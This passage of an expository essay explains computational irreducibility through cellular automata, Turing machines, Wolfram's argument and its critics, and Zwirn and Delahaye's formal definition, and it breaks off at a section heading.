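# Computational irreducibility and whether the universe could be simulated by anything shorter than itself

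## Rules, programs and three meanings of "shorter"

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its state at step n with substantially less computation than running all n steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed the idea in the 1980s, after experiments in which very simple programs produced output that looked random. The idea bears on whether, if the laws of physics are a program, a shorter program could produce the same universe.

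Wolfram suggested in *Ultimate Models for the Universe*, a section of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, that some simple program, run for long enough, might "reproduce our universe in every detail". That would be an exact simulation, a computation that reproduces its object without approximation. Laplace raised an older form of the question in *Essay on probabilities*, where he described an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and could therefore calculate the whole future and past. He did not ask how long a formula the intelligence would need, how much time the calculation would take, or how much memory it would require.

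Those omissions matter because a program can be "shorter" than another in its text, its running time or the memory it uses, and reducing one often increases another. A one-line program can run for a billion years. Showing how the three differ requires a system small enough to work through by hand.

### Cellular automata and their rule tables

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells whose values all update together at each step, following one fixed local rule. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, trace the idea to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, who in the 1940s wanted to simulate biological self-reproduction. Wolfram later concentrated on the simplest kind with interesting behaviour, the elementary cellular automaton. It is a single row of cells, endless in both directions, and each cell is either 0 (white) or 1 (black). A cell's next value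 depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours.

Three cells with two possible values each can form 2³ = 8 patterns, so a table with eight entries contains the entire law of such a world. Each entry can be 0 or 1, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. Wolfram numbers them in *More Cellular Automata* by listing the results for the patterns in order from 111 down to 000 and reading them as a number in base 2. For example, the table with results 00011110 is Rule 30, because 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30.

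| Pattern (left, centre, right) | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the three tables can be described in a sentence or so, as the formulas in *Elementary Cellular Automaton*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia MathWorld, show. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, whatever its own value. Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Under Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1.

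Suppose Rule 30 starts from a row with one black cell and white everywhere else. The next row comes from sliding a three-cell window along the current row, one cell at a time, and looking up each pattern in the table. Far from the black cell, the window shows only 000, which gives 0, so the white background stays white. Only a strip that widens by one cell on each side at every step needs computing.

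| Row | Patterns read from the row above | New row | Look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | 111 | 3 |
| 2 | 001, 011, 111, 110, 100 | 11001 | 5 |
| 3 | 001, 011, 110, 100, 001, 010, 100 | 1101111 | 7 |
| 4 | 001, 011, 110, 101, 011, 111, 111, 110, 100 | 110010001 | 9 |

Under Rule 90 the same start leads to 101, 10001, 1010101 and 100000001, and further rows form triangles nested inside triangles. Rule 30 does not settle into such a pattern. The column below the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, according to MathWorld's *Rule 30*, and it looked random enough for Wolfram's company to use the rule to generate random numbers in its Mathematica software.

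### Counting the work

Row n of the Rule 30 pattern is 2n + 1 cells wide, so reaching it by direct simulation takes 3 + 5 + 7 + … + (2n + 1) look-ups. The sum is n² + 2n. For row 4 it gives 24, which matches the last column of the table, and for row 1,000,000 it gives a little over a trillion. (Zwirn and Delahaye print n² − 1 because their sum stops one row early. The slip has no effect on their argument.)

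Computer scientists usually care less about the exact count than about how fast it grows, which they describe with a standard notation. f(n) = O(g(n)) means that there are constants c and n₀ such that |f(n)| is at most c·|g(n)| for every n above n₀. The direct simulation takes O(n²) look-ups, since n² + 2n is at most 3n² when n is at least 1. O gives only an upper bound, so lower bounds are written with Ω. In the version that Zwirn and Delahaye use, f(n) = Ω(g(n)) means that |f(n)| is at least some positive constant times |g(n)| for infinitely many n. Finally, f(n) = o(g(n)) means that f grows strictly more slowly than g, so that the ratio f(n)/g(n) approaches zero.

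This notation deliberately ignores constant factors. A program that needs only the centre cell of row n can skip the outer cells that are too far away to influence it in the remaining steps. This reduces the triangle of cells to the diamond that Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* uses to describe the direct method. The diamond has about half as many cells, but half of n² still quadruples when n doubles. MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* notes that a faster chip likewise reduces the elapsed time without providing a shortcut. A real shortcut would change the rate of growth, for instance from n² to n.

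It also matters whether the computer has to produce a system's state or its history. The state is everything about the system at one moment, and the history is the sequence of all its states up to some step. In the Rule 30 example, the state at step 4 is the single row 110010001, while the history is all five rows. The history up to step n fills (n + 1)² cells, so a machine that writes one cell at a time needs at least (n + 1)² steps to write it out. Direct simulation already comes close to that, so no shortcut to the complete history can save much. A shortcut to the state at step n could save much more, because the state has only 2n + 1 cells and writing it down takes far fewer steps than finding it by direct simulation.

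### Turing machines and universal computers

Counting steps and memory for computations other than rows of cells requires a standard machine. Turing (1936) described one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its current condition and the contents of that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. Turing's first example needs only four conditions to print 010101… forever on alternate squares. In the first, the machine prints a 0; in the second, it skips a square; in the third, it prints a 1; and in the fourth, it skips a square and returns to the first.

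The distinction between state and history also applies to Turing machines. A machine's state consists of the symbols on its tape, the position of the scanned square and its internal condition, and its history is the list of its states from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that the definition of computability assumes unlimited tape and time, so a function can count as computable even if computing it would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. With these assumptions, most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any step-by-step method can.

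Turing also noticed that a machine's table of instructions is a finite string of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. He used this to design a single machine that reads the description of any other machine and produces the same output. A machine or rule that can carry out any computation when given a suitable program is called a universal computer. Every laptop is a universal computer, except that its memory is limited.

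Universality does not require complicated parts. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110, with its eight-entry table, was a universal computer, and Cook, in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, published a proof in 2004. The rule never changes, so the program has to go into the starting row. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gave an explicit recipe for writing it there:

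1. Convert the Turing machine into a tag system, a simpler device that repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the back, depending on what it deleted.
2. Convert that into a cyclic tag system, which works through a fixed list of strings in rotation. It deletes one symbol from the front at each step and adds the current string from the list at the back if the deleted symbol was a "yes".
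3. Translate the "yes" and "no" symbols and the list into blocks of 0s and 1s. The result is a central stretch for the data, with one repeating pattern to its left and another to its right.

When Rule 110 runs on this row, the blocks turn into small structures that move across a regular background, and their collisions carry out the deletions and additions. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears in the pattern if and only if the original Turing machine halts. Researchers at first thought that the translation slowed the computation exponentially, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that the slowdown is only polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the original running time. Rule 110 is therefore reasonably efficient as well as universal, and Wolfram bases his case that irreducible processes are common on universality.

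### Text, running time and memory

The standard measure of the length of a program's text is Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x) for an object x, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that, on some fixed universal computer, outputs x and stops.

Row 1,000,000 of the Rule 30 pattern has 2,000,001 cells. A program that prints it needs only the eight entries of the table, the number 1,000,000 (20 bits) and a few lines of instructions for sliding the window along, so its text is thousands of times shorter than its output. Almost the same text will produce the whole history up to that row, which has about a trillion cells. But the program still performs over a trillion look-ups. If the universe runs on a simple rule, its program could be short only in the length of its text. Wolfram concedes that, although one can in principle always find out what a program does by running it, an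 explicit simulation of the whole universe is "almost by definition out of the question".

Another program for the same row contains all 2,000,001 digits and an instruction to print them. It finishes in about two million steps instead of a trillion, but its text is as long as the row. Someone also has to find the digits first. Zwirn and Delahaye observe that a program of this kind is always the fastest way to produce a fixed, finite result, so it is pointless to ask whether one particular row has a shortcut. The question makes sense for a single program that takes any n and produces row n, because no finite text can list all the rows.

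Some rules do have such a program. Under Rule 254, a cell becomes 1 if it or either neighbour is 1, so a single black cell grows into a solid black block and row n is 2n + 1 ones. Direct simulation needs n² + 2n look-ups to reach row n, whereas a program that writes 2n + 1 ones needs a number of steps proportional to n, and its text is no longer than the simulator's. For Rule 30, nobody has found a comparable program or proved that none can exist. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling how much computation a single cell of the centre column requires. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) leaves that question open. The exact wording of "no shortcut" is also in dispute, because "substantially less computation" can mean several things.

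A simulation can use much less memory than time. A computer simulating n steps of Rule 30 can overwrite each row with the next, so it holds only about 2n cells at a time while making its n² look-ups. Its memory is therefore close to the square root of its running time. For computations in general, the best result until recently saved only a logarithmic factor. John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed in the 1970s that t steps of computation fit into memory of order t/log t. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proved that if a Turing machine with several tapes answers a yes-or-no question in t steps, another machine can answer it with memory of order √(t log t). For a trillion steps, that is about six million cells, up to a constant factor.

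The method cuts the original run into blocks of consecutive steps. Computing a block requires the results of only a few earlier blocks, each of which depends on a few others, so the whole run forms a tree with the final answer at the root. Williams evaluates the tree with an algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz that uses very little memory. It may recompute the same block many times instead of storing every result until it is needed, so the method saves memory but does not shorten the run.

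For elementary cellular automata the theorem brings no improvement, since row-by-row simulation already uses as little memory. In three dimensions it can save a great deal. Starting from one black cell on a background that stays white, a three-dimensional automaton whose cells respond only to their immediate neighbours can fill a cube of about 8n³ cells after n steps. Direct simulation takes a number of updates proportional to n⁴, and a Turing machine with several tapes can match that rate by sweeping through the cube once per step. With t = n⁴, Williams's bound implies that the memory needed to determine whether any chosen cell is black at step n grows no faster than n²√(log n). For large n this is far less than the memory needed to store the whole cube. A computer could therefore report every cell correctly without ever having room to store them all at once, although with this method it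 would have to restart the calculation for each cell.

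## Wolfram's claim and the argument for it

Wolfram claims that, for most systems that behave in complicated ways, no method can reach the outcome much sooner than the system itself does. The claim is about how long a simulation takes, which a shorter program or a smaller memory does not reduce.

### From the 1985 paper to the 2002 book

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) noted that physical theories describe processes as computations that turn earlier data into later data, and that computers are physical objects that obey physical laws. Much of theoretical physics consists of finding calculations that give the same result as following every step but take less work. Wolfram argued that this can succeed when the calculation is more sophisticated than anything the system can do. But some physical systems are computers, and a computer can compute its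 own future behavior "only by explicitly following it through". He concluded that irreducibility occurs whenever a physical system can act as a computer.

The paper illustrates how much computation a shortcut could save with the problem of finding the value of one cell of a cellular automaton, t steps after a given finite starting pattern. Writing down t takes only about log₂ t binary digits. If the rule produces a repeating pattern, a computer can find the cell's value in roughly the time it takes to read those digits. If the rule is a universal computer, Wolfram argued, finding the value requires a simulation about t steps long, which is exponentially longer. For t = 1,000,000, that means about 20 steps for the repeating pattern and a million for the universal computer. In the 2002 book, Wolfram showed cellular automata that reach the shorter time for repetitive and nested patterns. They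 start with the digits of a cell's position in their first row and produce that cell's colour after one step per digit. He did not count a rule that performs several steps at once as a shortcut, because such a rule is more complicated and may save no effort.

In the 1985 paper, Wolfram argued that irreducibility is common. Physicists already knew how to make universal computers out of electric circuits, networks of chemical reactions and gases of hard spheres with obstructions, but he called these constructions "arcane" and conceded that irreducibility would be rare if it occurred only there. As evidence that it is common, he pointed to the many systems that scientists in practice study only by simulation. He also expected to find it in systems that are not universal, because a system that cannot perform every computation may still perform some that nobody can shorten.

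Wolfram generalized the claim in *A New Kind of Science*, writing that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". He traced the idea to his work on the Rule 30 pattern, where he had spent a great deal of time looking for a procedure that would give the colour of each cell directly and had made little progress. The book added the principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform "computations of equivalent sophistication". Wolfram meant that there is essentially one highest level of sophistication and that almost everything complex reaches it.

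With the principle in place, the argument for irreducibility that Wolfram gives can be set out as follows:

1. Every physical process is a computation.
2. Almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform computations of equal sophistication.
3. Making a prediction is also a physical process, so a predictor's computations are no more sophisticated than those of the systems it studies.
4. A predictor can outrun a system in general only if its computations are more sophisticated than the system's.
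5. Therefore no predictor can in general outrun a system whose behaviour is not obviously simple.

The third premise follows from the first two, given that people and their computers are physical. The others need separate examination.

### Processes as computations

Wolfram says that any process can be viewed as a computation. On a weak reading, this means only that definite rules turn earlier states into later ones, which most physicists would accept for most theories. The argument depends on a stronger claim, the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a universal computer can reproduce any physical process. If that were false, someone might build a predictor out of a process that no Turing machine can imitate, and it might outrun everything else. In 1985 Wolfram based the thesis on the assumption that a region of space holds only a finite density of information, and that the information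 travels at a finite rate through a space with finitely many dimensions. If the assumption fails, so does the argument that no physical device could shorten an irreducible process.

Even if it holds, the thesis concerns only what a computer could work out with unlimited time.

### How common universality is

The best evidence for the second premise is that very simple rules can be universal. In a review of the book for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, the mathematician Lawrence Gray (2003) observed that Wolfram needed a simple cellular automaton capable of highly complex behaviour to make his case convincing, and that Rule 110 filled this role. Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal while assisting Wolfram with the book. In 2007 Wolfram offered a prize for proving whether an even smaller device, a Turing machine with two states and three symbols, is universal. A proof that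 it is universal soon won the prize, although the proof requires the tape to start with an infinite pattern.

In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) lowered the threshold for universality in another way, by assigning three different rules to the cells of a row in a repeating order. Each rule is trivial when used alone and, unlike Rule 110, none distinguishes left from right. Together they reproduce Rule 110, and from random starting rows the arrangement settles into doing so more than 90% of the time. The result is good evidence that universality does not need complicated parts, but it does not show that a system nobody has arranged will be universal.

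Rule 30 is a hard case for Wolfram's principle, which implies that it should be universal because its pattern is not obviously simple. Nobody has proved that it is. Wolfram acknowledged in 2002 that few systems were known for certain to be universal, and that Rule 30's behaviour might be too random for anyone to harness. Programming a cellular automaton requires structures that carry information intact from place to place, like the moving blocks in Rule 110, and a pattern that scrambles everything may have none. Wolfram replied that he had some evidence for universality and could see no regularity that would prevent it. Fifteen years after the book appeared, he still wrote of the principle, "It might not be true," and allowed that Rule 30 might perform a fundamentally simpler computation than the air in a hurricane.

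The phrase "obviously simple" is also a problem, because what is obvious depends on the observer. A pattern could look complex and still have a shortcut. Wolfram found one class of systems like this, and said he strongly suspected that such cases are very rare. MathWorld therefore limits the claim to systems that arise naturally or from simple rules, excluding artificially constructed ones. This limit is reasonable, but it makes the principle hard to refute, because a defender can call almost any counterexample contrived. There is also no agreed way to count systems, so "almost all" has no definite meaning.

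In *Is the Universe a Universal Computer?*, a review of the book for *Science*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell identified two supports for Wolfram's view that simple rules are responsible for most of the complexity in nature: simple rules very commonly produce complexity, and some natural phenomena look like the pictures that the rules produce. The resemblance is weak evidence about computation, because a program that prints a stored copy of the Rule 30 pattern produces the same picture as Rule 30 but does hardly any computing.

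Scott Aaronson (2002), in a review for readers in quantum computing, objected instead that the principle seemed to express the conventional wisdom of theoretical computer science, which had been accumulating examples of unexpectedly universal systems for decades. He also noted that every tiny universal machine then known needed its program written in an extremely complicated code. Even when the rule table is short, then, much of the difficulty may lie in preparing the starting row. He wanted to see a very short program that solves a problem of independent interest, such as multiplying matrices, with the input written in a standard way. He judged that Wolfram came nowhere near providing one.

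### Universal systems with easy runs

A system is universal because of what it does from suitable starting states, which doesn't determine what it does from others. Rule 110 turns the pattern 000 into 0, so a row of only white cells (0s) stays white forever. Anyone can predict that row a million steps ahead without computing the steps in between. Likewise, a laptop is still universal while it repeats a single instruction.

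Wolfram anticipated this point. His principle includes the claim that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs sophisticated computations even from typical simple starting states. If true, this claim would close the gap, but Cook's theorem does not prove it, because the theorem concerns rows that encode a program and a single black cell does not encode one.

A proof in Aaronson's review shows that typical cases can be much easier than the worst ones. The problem is to decide whether, under Rule 110 on a finite row of n cells, any starting row that passes a given quick test leads to a randomly chosen final row in exactly t steps, where t is bounded by a fixed power of n. Every row has exactly one successor, so there are only 2ⁿ histories of length t, and on average one of them ends at each final row. For most final rows, a computer can therefore trace the possible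 predecessors backwards, keeping a short list, and test each candidate at the end, instead of searching all 2ⁿ starting rows. This takes polynomial time and fails for only a small fraction of final rows. Some of those may be hard, but the rule's universality does not make the typical instance hard.

### Problems of intermediate difficulty

A more technical objection to the idea of a single top level comes from computability theory. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any given program, whether it will ever stop, and no program can do this correctly in every case. The same limit applies to universal systems such as Rule 110. A method for predicting whether the sequence that signals halting would ever appear in a Rule 110 pattern could be used to solve the halting problem.

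The logician Emil Post considered problems in which a program can eventually confirm every "yes" answer, just as running a program until it halts confirms that it halts. He asked whether such a problem could be unsolvable yet easier than the halting problem, so that even a complete list of its answers would not let anyone solve the halting problem. According to *Priority method*, an online encyclopedia entry, Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved in the 1950s that such problems exist.

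Wolfram illustrates their construction with two rows of cells, all white at first. A procedure turns some cells black and never turns one back. It works through all possible programs and makes sure that each one gets at least one cell of either row wrong, even if it can consult the whole of the other row. A later black cell may undo this for a while, but only finitely often for any given program, so no program can compute either of the final rows from the other.

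Both rows are therefore of intermediate difficulty. If a program could compute one row unaided, it could also do so with the other row available, simply by ignoring it. And if one row were enough to solve the halting problem, it would also be enough to compute the other row, because asking whether a cell ever turns black is the same as asking whether a certain program ever halts. (Wolfram's note has this relation back to front. The rows do reduce to the halting problem, and it is the halting problem that does not reduce to them.)

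Wolfram replied that all the known examples have very intricate rules, and that they avoid universality only in the part of their behaviour that mathematicians choose to call the output, while almost everything else inside them is universal. This is a fair description of the Friedberg–Muchnik construction, which has to run every possible program. But it covers only the examples found so far, and Wolfram did not prove that a simple rule could not be intermediate too. The objection weakens the second premise more than the conclusion, because an intermediate system would not be universal, yet no program could predict its eventual outcome in every case.

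### Equal power and unequal speed

The fourth premise is the weakest. Two computers have equal power if each can compute whatever the other can, given enough time, but one may still outrun the other. For example, a schoolchild who sums the numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n + 1)/2 finishes far sooner than one who adds them one after another, though the first child has no more computational power than the second.

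A universal system can also take many more steps than it needs, so it would not be enough for Wolfram to answer that adding numbers is an obviously simple process. Any universal computer can be slowed down so that it performs its first real step at time 2, its second at time 4, its third at time 8 and so on, and only counts in between. The slowed machine is still universal, because it carries out every computation eventually. But anyone can find its state at time 1,000,000 by running the original computer for 19 steps and working out where the counter stands. The statement that irreducibility occurs whenever a system can act as a computer therefore needs the further condition that the computer is reasonably fast.

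Wolfram's 1985 example did contain such a condition. He assumed that a universal cellular automaton can carry out any computation of length t in a number of steps polynomial in t. When the book came out, nobody had shown that Rule 110 could do this. Aaronson pointed out that the known translation into tag systems was exponentially slow, so n steps of Rule 110 might contain only about log n steps of the translated computation, much as in the slowed machine. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rule 110*, the faster 2006 translation by Neary and Woods replaces the tag systems with clockwise Turing machines, which have a looped tape and a head that moves around it in only one direction. Because this translation's slowdown is only polynomial, no method can reduce a million steps to twenty for every starting row, provided that some Turing machine computations have no shortcut of that size. Milder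 shortcuts, such as a reduction from n² steps to n, are not ruled out.

Quantum computers are a physical example of the same difficulty. A Turing machine can compute anything a quantum computer can, given enough time, but computer scientists expect quantum computers to solve certain problems much faster. If "sophistication" refers only to what a machine can compute, a quantum computer is no more sophisticated than a laptop and can still be faster, so the fourth premise is false. If the word also covers speed, the two are not equally sophisticated, and the second premise is doubtful. Wolfram suspected in 2002 that the quantum advantage would turn out to reflect idealisations in the physicists' models. Aaronson objected that Wolfram seemed to hedge about which idealisations he meant.

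The argument lacks a reason to think that complex systems compute their own futures efficiently. Wolfram suggested in 1985 that for many physical systems "their own evolution is effectively the most efficient procedure" for finding their future. Neither universality nor the fact that the predictor is physical establishes this. Wolfram came closer to the right quantity in a note in his 2002 book, where he proposed that the amount of computation in a process could be the smallest number of applications of the universe's fundamental rules that would reproduce it. A process would then be irreducible if it used about as many applications as that minimum. Nobody can calculate this number without knowing the fundamental rules, and even for a known rule, someone would have to prove that no other procedure needs fewer applications.

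### What Wolfram holds now

Wolfram returned to the question of speed in a January 2026 essay, *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*. He concedes that irreducibility is hard to define exactly and that researchers have usually had no rigorous way to show it in a particular case. He ran every Turing machine of certain small sizes instead of arguing from equivalence. Each machine starts with a binary number on its tape and stops if its head moves to the right of where it began, and the digits then left on the tape are its answer.

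There are 4,096 such machines with two internal states and two symbols. Of these, 2,017 stop for every input, and together they compute 189 different functions. The most trivial function, which returns the input unchanged, is computed by 299 machines. Some of them take a fixed number of steps, others take a number proportional to the length of the input, and a few take exponentially many because they count through an enormous range of numbers before restoring the original one. Machines of the same size and kind can therefore produce identical results at very different speeds.

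The same enumeration can also prove that a function has no shortcut among machines of a given size. Wolfram checked every machine of this size and found that, for eight of the 189 functions, none can handle every n-digit input in fewer than about 2n² steps. He calls a function irreducible relative to a given size if only one machine of that size computes it, because no other machine of that size can then compute it faster. By this definition, 105 of the 189 functions are irreducible.

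This relative irreducibility can disappear when larger machines are allowed, as one of Wolfram's own examples shows. A certain machine with three internal conditions takes about 4ⁿ steps in the worst case, and no other machine of its size computes the same function. But among the 4,294,967,296 machines with four conditions, one computes it in at most 7 steps, however long the input. In another case, 1,602 four-condition machines compute the same function as a slow three-condition machine, and none is appreciably faster. Wolfram expects the second outcome to become more common as the machines get larger, so that some functions would be absolutely irreducible.

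Aaronson had already criticised the version of this programme that appeared in the 2002 book. He pointed out that the number of machines grows exponentially with their size, and that working out what a single machine does can be as hard as the halting problem. He doubted that the method would reach even five conditions, and the new essay goes up to four. Its lower bounds hold for small machines, but they leave open whether a larger program would be faster, which is what the general claim is about.

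Wolfram has become more explicit that his claim is unproven, but he still makes it. Wolfram (2026), in *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful*, calls irreducibility the central phenomenon of ruliology, his name for the study of what simple rules do. He now applies it to biology, where in his account it supplies the complex forms on which natural selection acts. His emphasis when describing observers has changed more. In 2002 he stressed that observers are computationally equivalent to the systems they observe. In the January 2026 essay he instead emphasizes that observers like us are "computationally bounded", and so take in only a small part of all possible computation. These descriptions are compatible because a mind can be capable of the same kind of computation as the system it observes but do much less of it.

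### Patches of reducibility

Some questions about a system can be easy even if it is irreducible in Wolfram's sense. The 1985 paper ends by allowing that some questions may have simpler answers, and Wolfram now expects every irreducible system to contain what he calls pockets of computational reducibility. He gives two examples in the book. In the Rule 30 pattern, a short calculation shows whether a cell lies outside the growing triangle, where every cell is white. In Rule 110, one can skip ahead a limited number of steps where the moving structures are few and far apart.

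Some pockets of reducibility are easy to guarantee. If an elementary rule keeps a white background white, every cell outside the triangle is white, which already answers infinitely many questions. The expectation of pockets is interesting only if they also contain questions that people want answered. Wolfram thinks they have in the past, and that this explains both the success and the limits of traditional physics. A formula can give the position of a single idealised planet because the planet's motion is reducible, and scientists made less progress where the behaviour was less simple.

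The same idea appears in Wolfram's July 2026 essay on software errors. As MathWorld summarises it, a program can match its specification on every tested input and still fail on a later one. A formal proof can guarantee a particular property by using a pocket of reducibility, but no finite summary captures everything an irreducible program does.

### Why chaos and the halting problem are different

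Chaos theory also explains why simple laws can give unpredictable results, but it attributes the unpredictability to imprecise measurements. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting state grows until it ruins the forecast. Irreducibility would remain even if the starting state were known perfectly, as it is when Rule 30 begins with a single black cell. A system can also be sensitive to errors without being irreducible. If someone changes one cell in the starting row of Rule 90, the difference spreads by one cell in each direction at every step, yet anyone who knows the starting row exactly can use a shortcut to predict later rows.

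The halting problem is about what happens eventually, with no limit on the number of steps. Wolfram compares cellular automaton patterns that may die out, start to repeat or grow for ever. Running one for a thousand steps shows which it will do only if it dies out or starts to repeat within that time. Irreducibility, by contrast, is about how much computation it takes to find the state at a given step n, which simulation always reaches eventually.

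Undecidability and irreducibility can each occur without the other. No program can decide in every case whether the slowed universal computer will ever halt, but finding its state at step n is easy. Conversely, a cellular automaton with N cells, each black or white, has 2ᴺ possible states, so it must begin to repeat within 2ᴺ steps and its fate is always decidable. Finding that fate may still take a very long time. Wolfram noted in 1985 that if the rule is universal, the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in N. Computer scientists conjecture, but have not proved, that no method solves all such problems in polynomial time.

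## An exact definition, and what is proved about speed-ups

Taken literally, Wolfram's claim defines a system as irreducible if every method of finding its state at step n passes through all the earlier states. Zwirn and Delahaye tried to formalize this definition and found it too strict to be useful.

### Why "run every step" is not a definition

The definition has to concern a single program that takes any n as input, since a program can always print a stored copy of one row. Even then, there is nearly always a faster program. By the linear speed-up theorem, if a Turing machine with several tapes answers a yes-or-no question about an input of ℓ symbols in f(ℓ) steps, then for any ε > 0 another machine answers it in εf(ℓ) + ℓ steps. The faster machine uses a larger alphabet, so that each square of its tape holds the contents of m neighbouring squares of the original. It reads one packed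 square and the squares on either side of it, which takes four moves. These three squares contain everything the original machine could read in its next m steps, so the new machine can look up the outcome in its table of instructions and record it in two more moves. Six steps thus replace m. With m = 600, the machine runs a hundred times faster, apart from the time it takes to pack the input. But its alphabet needs up to 2⁶⁰⁰ symbols, and its table of instructions has to cover them all, which makes the program enormously longer. A definition can exclude this kind of gain by ignoring constant factors.

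The number of steps also depends on the type of machine. A Turing machine with one tape needs on the order of ℓ² steps to check whether a string of ℓ symbols reads the same backwards, because its head has to travel between the two ends. With two tapes, it needs only on the order of ℓ steps. Zwirn and Delahaye calculate that a one-tape machine needs on the order of n³ steps to write out n rows of an elementary cellular automaton, whereas a two-tape machine needs only on the order of n² because it can read one row while writing the next. A one-tape machine can imitate any machine with more tapes in at most the order of the square of its time. This difference can be as large as the greatest possible speed-up for Rule 30, which is from n² to n because row n has 2n + 1 cells to write. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore compare machines with several tapes.

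A program can get the right answer without going through the system's own states. For example, it could compute every row of Rule 30 with black and white exchanged, and exchange them back only in the last row. Its intermediate rows would belong to Rule 135, but it would take as much work as running Rule 30, so it would not be a shortcut. If such programs counted as exceptions to irreducibility, no system would be irreducible.

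A remedy that ignored how a program reaches a row, and required only that no program be faster than simulation, would count some very simple systems as irreducible. Under Rule 2, a single black cell moves one place to the left at every step. A machine that updates only the cells that change can simulate n steps in time proportional to n, and a program that writes row n directly also needs time proportional to n, because it has to write the white cells in between. Skipping the earlier rows gains nothing, yet the behaviour is trivial to predict. Zwirn and Delahaye also rejected definitions based on the length or running time of the shortest program for each row, because irreducibility concerns how the rows follow from one another.

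### A definition based on the path

Their solution was to require that every program follow approximately the same path as the system, and to say exactly what "approximately" means. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, revised the details after Serge Grigorieff found a counterexample to the first version. The revised definition applies to any function f(n), such as the state of a cellular automaton at step n, and has four parts:

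1. A program computes f only if it works for every n.
2. A step-by-step machine is a program that, on the way to f(n), writes down f(1), f(2) and so on in order.
3. A step-by-step machine is efficient if no other step-by-step machine for f is faster by more than a constant factor. For Rule 30, an efficient machine takes on the order of n² steps, because the rows contain that many cells.
4. An approximation of a step-by-step machine writes down other results, r₁, r₂ and so on, from which a fixed program P can quickly recover f(1), f(2) and so on. "Quickly" means that P recovers f(i) in at most a constant multiple of T\*(i)/i steps, where T\*(i) is the time that the fastest program of any kind takes to find f(i).

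If Rule 30 has no shortcut, T\*(i) is on the order of i², and P may take on the order of i steps. That is enough time to swap the colours in a row of 2i + 1 cells, but not to compute the row from the beginning. The original version required P's running time to grow strictly more slowly than i, which would not have been enough even to write the row.

A function is strongly irreducible if every program that computes it runs, for every n, an approximation of this kind and then applies P to the last result. It is irreducible if every such program does this for infinitely many n. The weaker definition is needed for sequences that mix hard and easy terms. If f is strongly irreducible, the sequence f(1), 1, f(2), 1, f(3), 1, … is irreducible, although every second term is easy to compute.

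Zwirn proved that no program can compute a strongly irreducible function faster than an efficient step-by-step machine does, except by a constant factor. Take any program M for the function. By definition, M writes down r₁, r₂ and so on as it runs. Now change M so that it pauses after each result, uses P to recover f(i), writes that down and continues. The changed program is a step-by-step machine, so it can't beat the efficient one. If T\*(i) grows like a power of i, the pauses add up to at most the order of T\*(n) steps, and M needs at least about that many anyway. The changes therefore slow M down by no more than a constant factor, and M can't have been much faster than the efficient machine in the first place. (Zwirn's general proof assumes that running times are convex functions of n, which is true of n² but not of every program's running time.)

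The theorem follows easily because the definition assumes so much. Proving that a particular system satisfies the definition is far harder, because the proof must cover every possible program. Zwirn and Delahaye offered six candidates without proof: 2ⁿ in base 10, n!, the nth prime number, Rule 30, Rule 110, and the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x), computed to a limited number of digits.

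At least three of these fail. A program can get from 2 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ with nine squarings and five doublings, passing through only 14 of the 999 smaller powers. With a fast method of multiplication, finding 2ⁿ this way takes little more than time proportional to n, whereas writing out all the powers up to 2ⁿ takes on the order of n² steps. By Zwirn's theorem, the function can't be strongly irreducible. A program can likewise calculate n! without producing the smaller factorials, by multiplying the numbers in pairs, then multiplying the products in pairs, and so on. And a logistic map computed to a fixed number of digits has only finitely many values, so it must eventually repeat. Once it does, a program can use simple division to find the value at any later step.

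Zwirn later suggested counting problems as candidates, such as finding how many of the first n words in a list pass some test. A program apparently has to check the words one by one, although this depends on the test. If every word passes, the answer is n. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) added Langton's ant, an imaginary ant that walks on a grid, turning according to the colour of each square and changing that colour. From a blank grid, it wanders for about 10,000 steps and then builds a straight path in a pattern that repeats every 104 steps, so this starting state has an obvious shortcut. Zwirn acknowledged that proving any of the candidates irreducible is "currently out of reach". There may be no function that satisfies the definition.

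### What diagonal arguments prove

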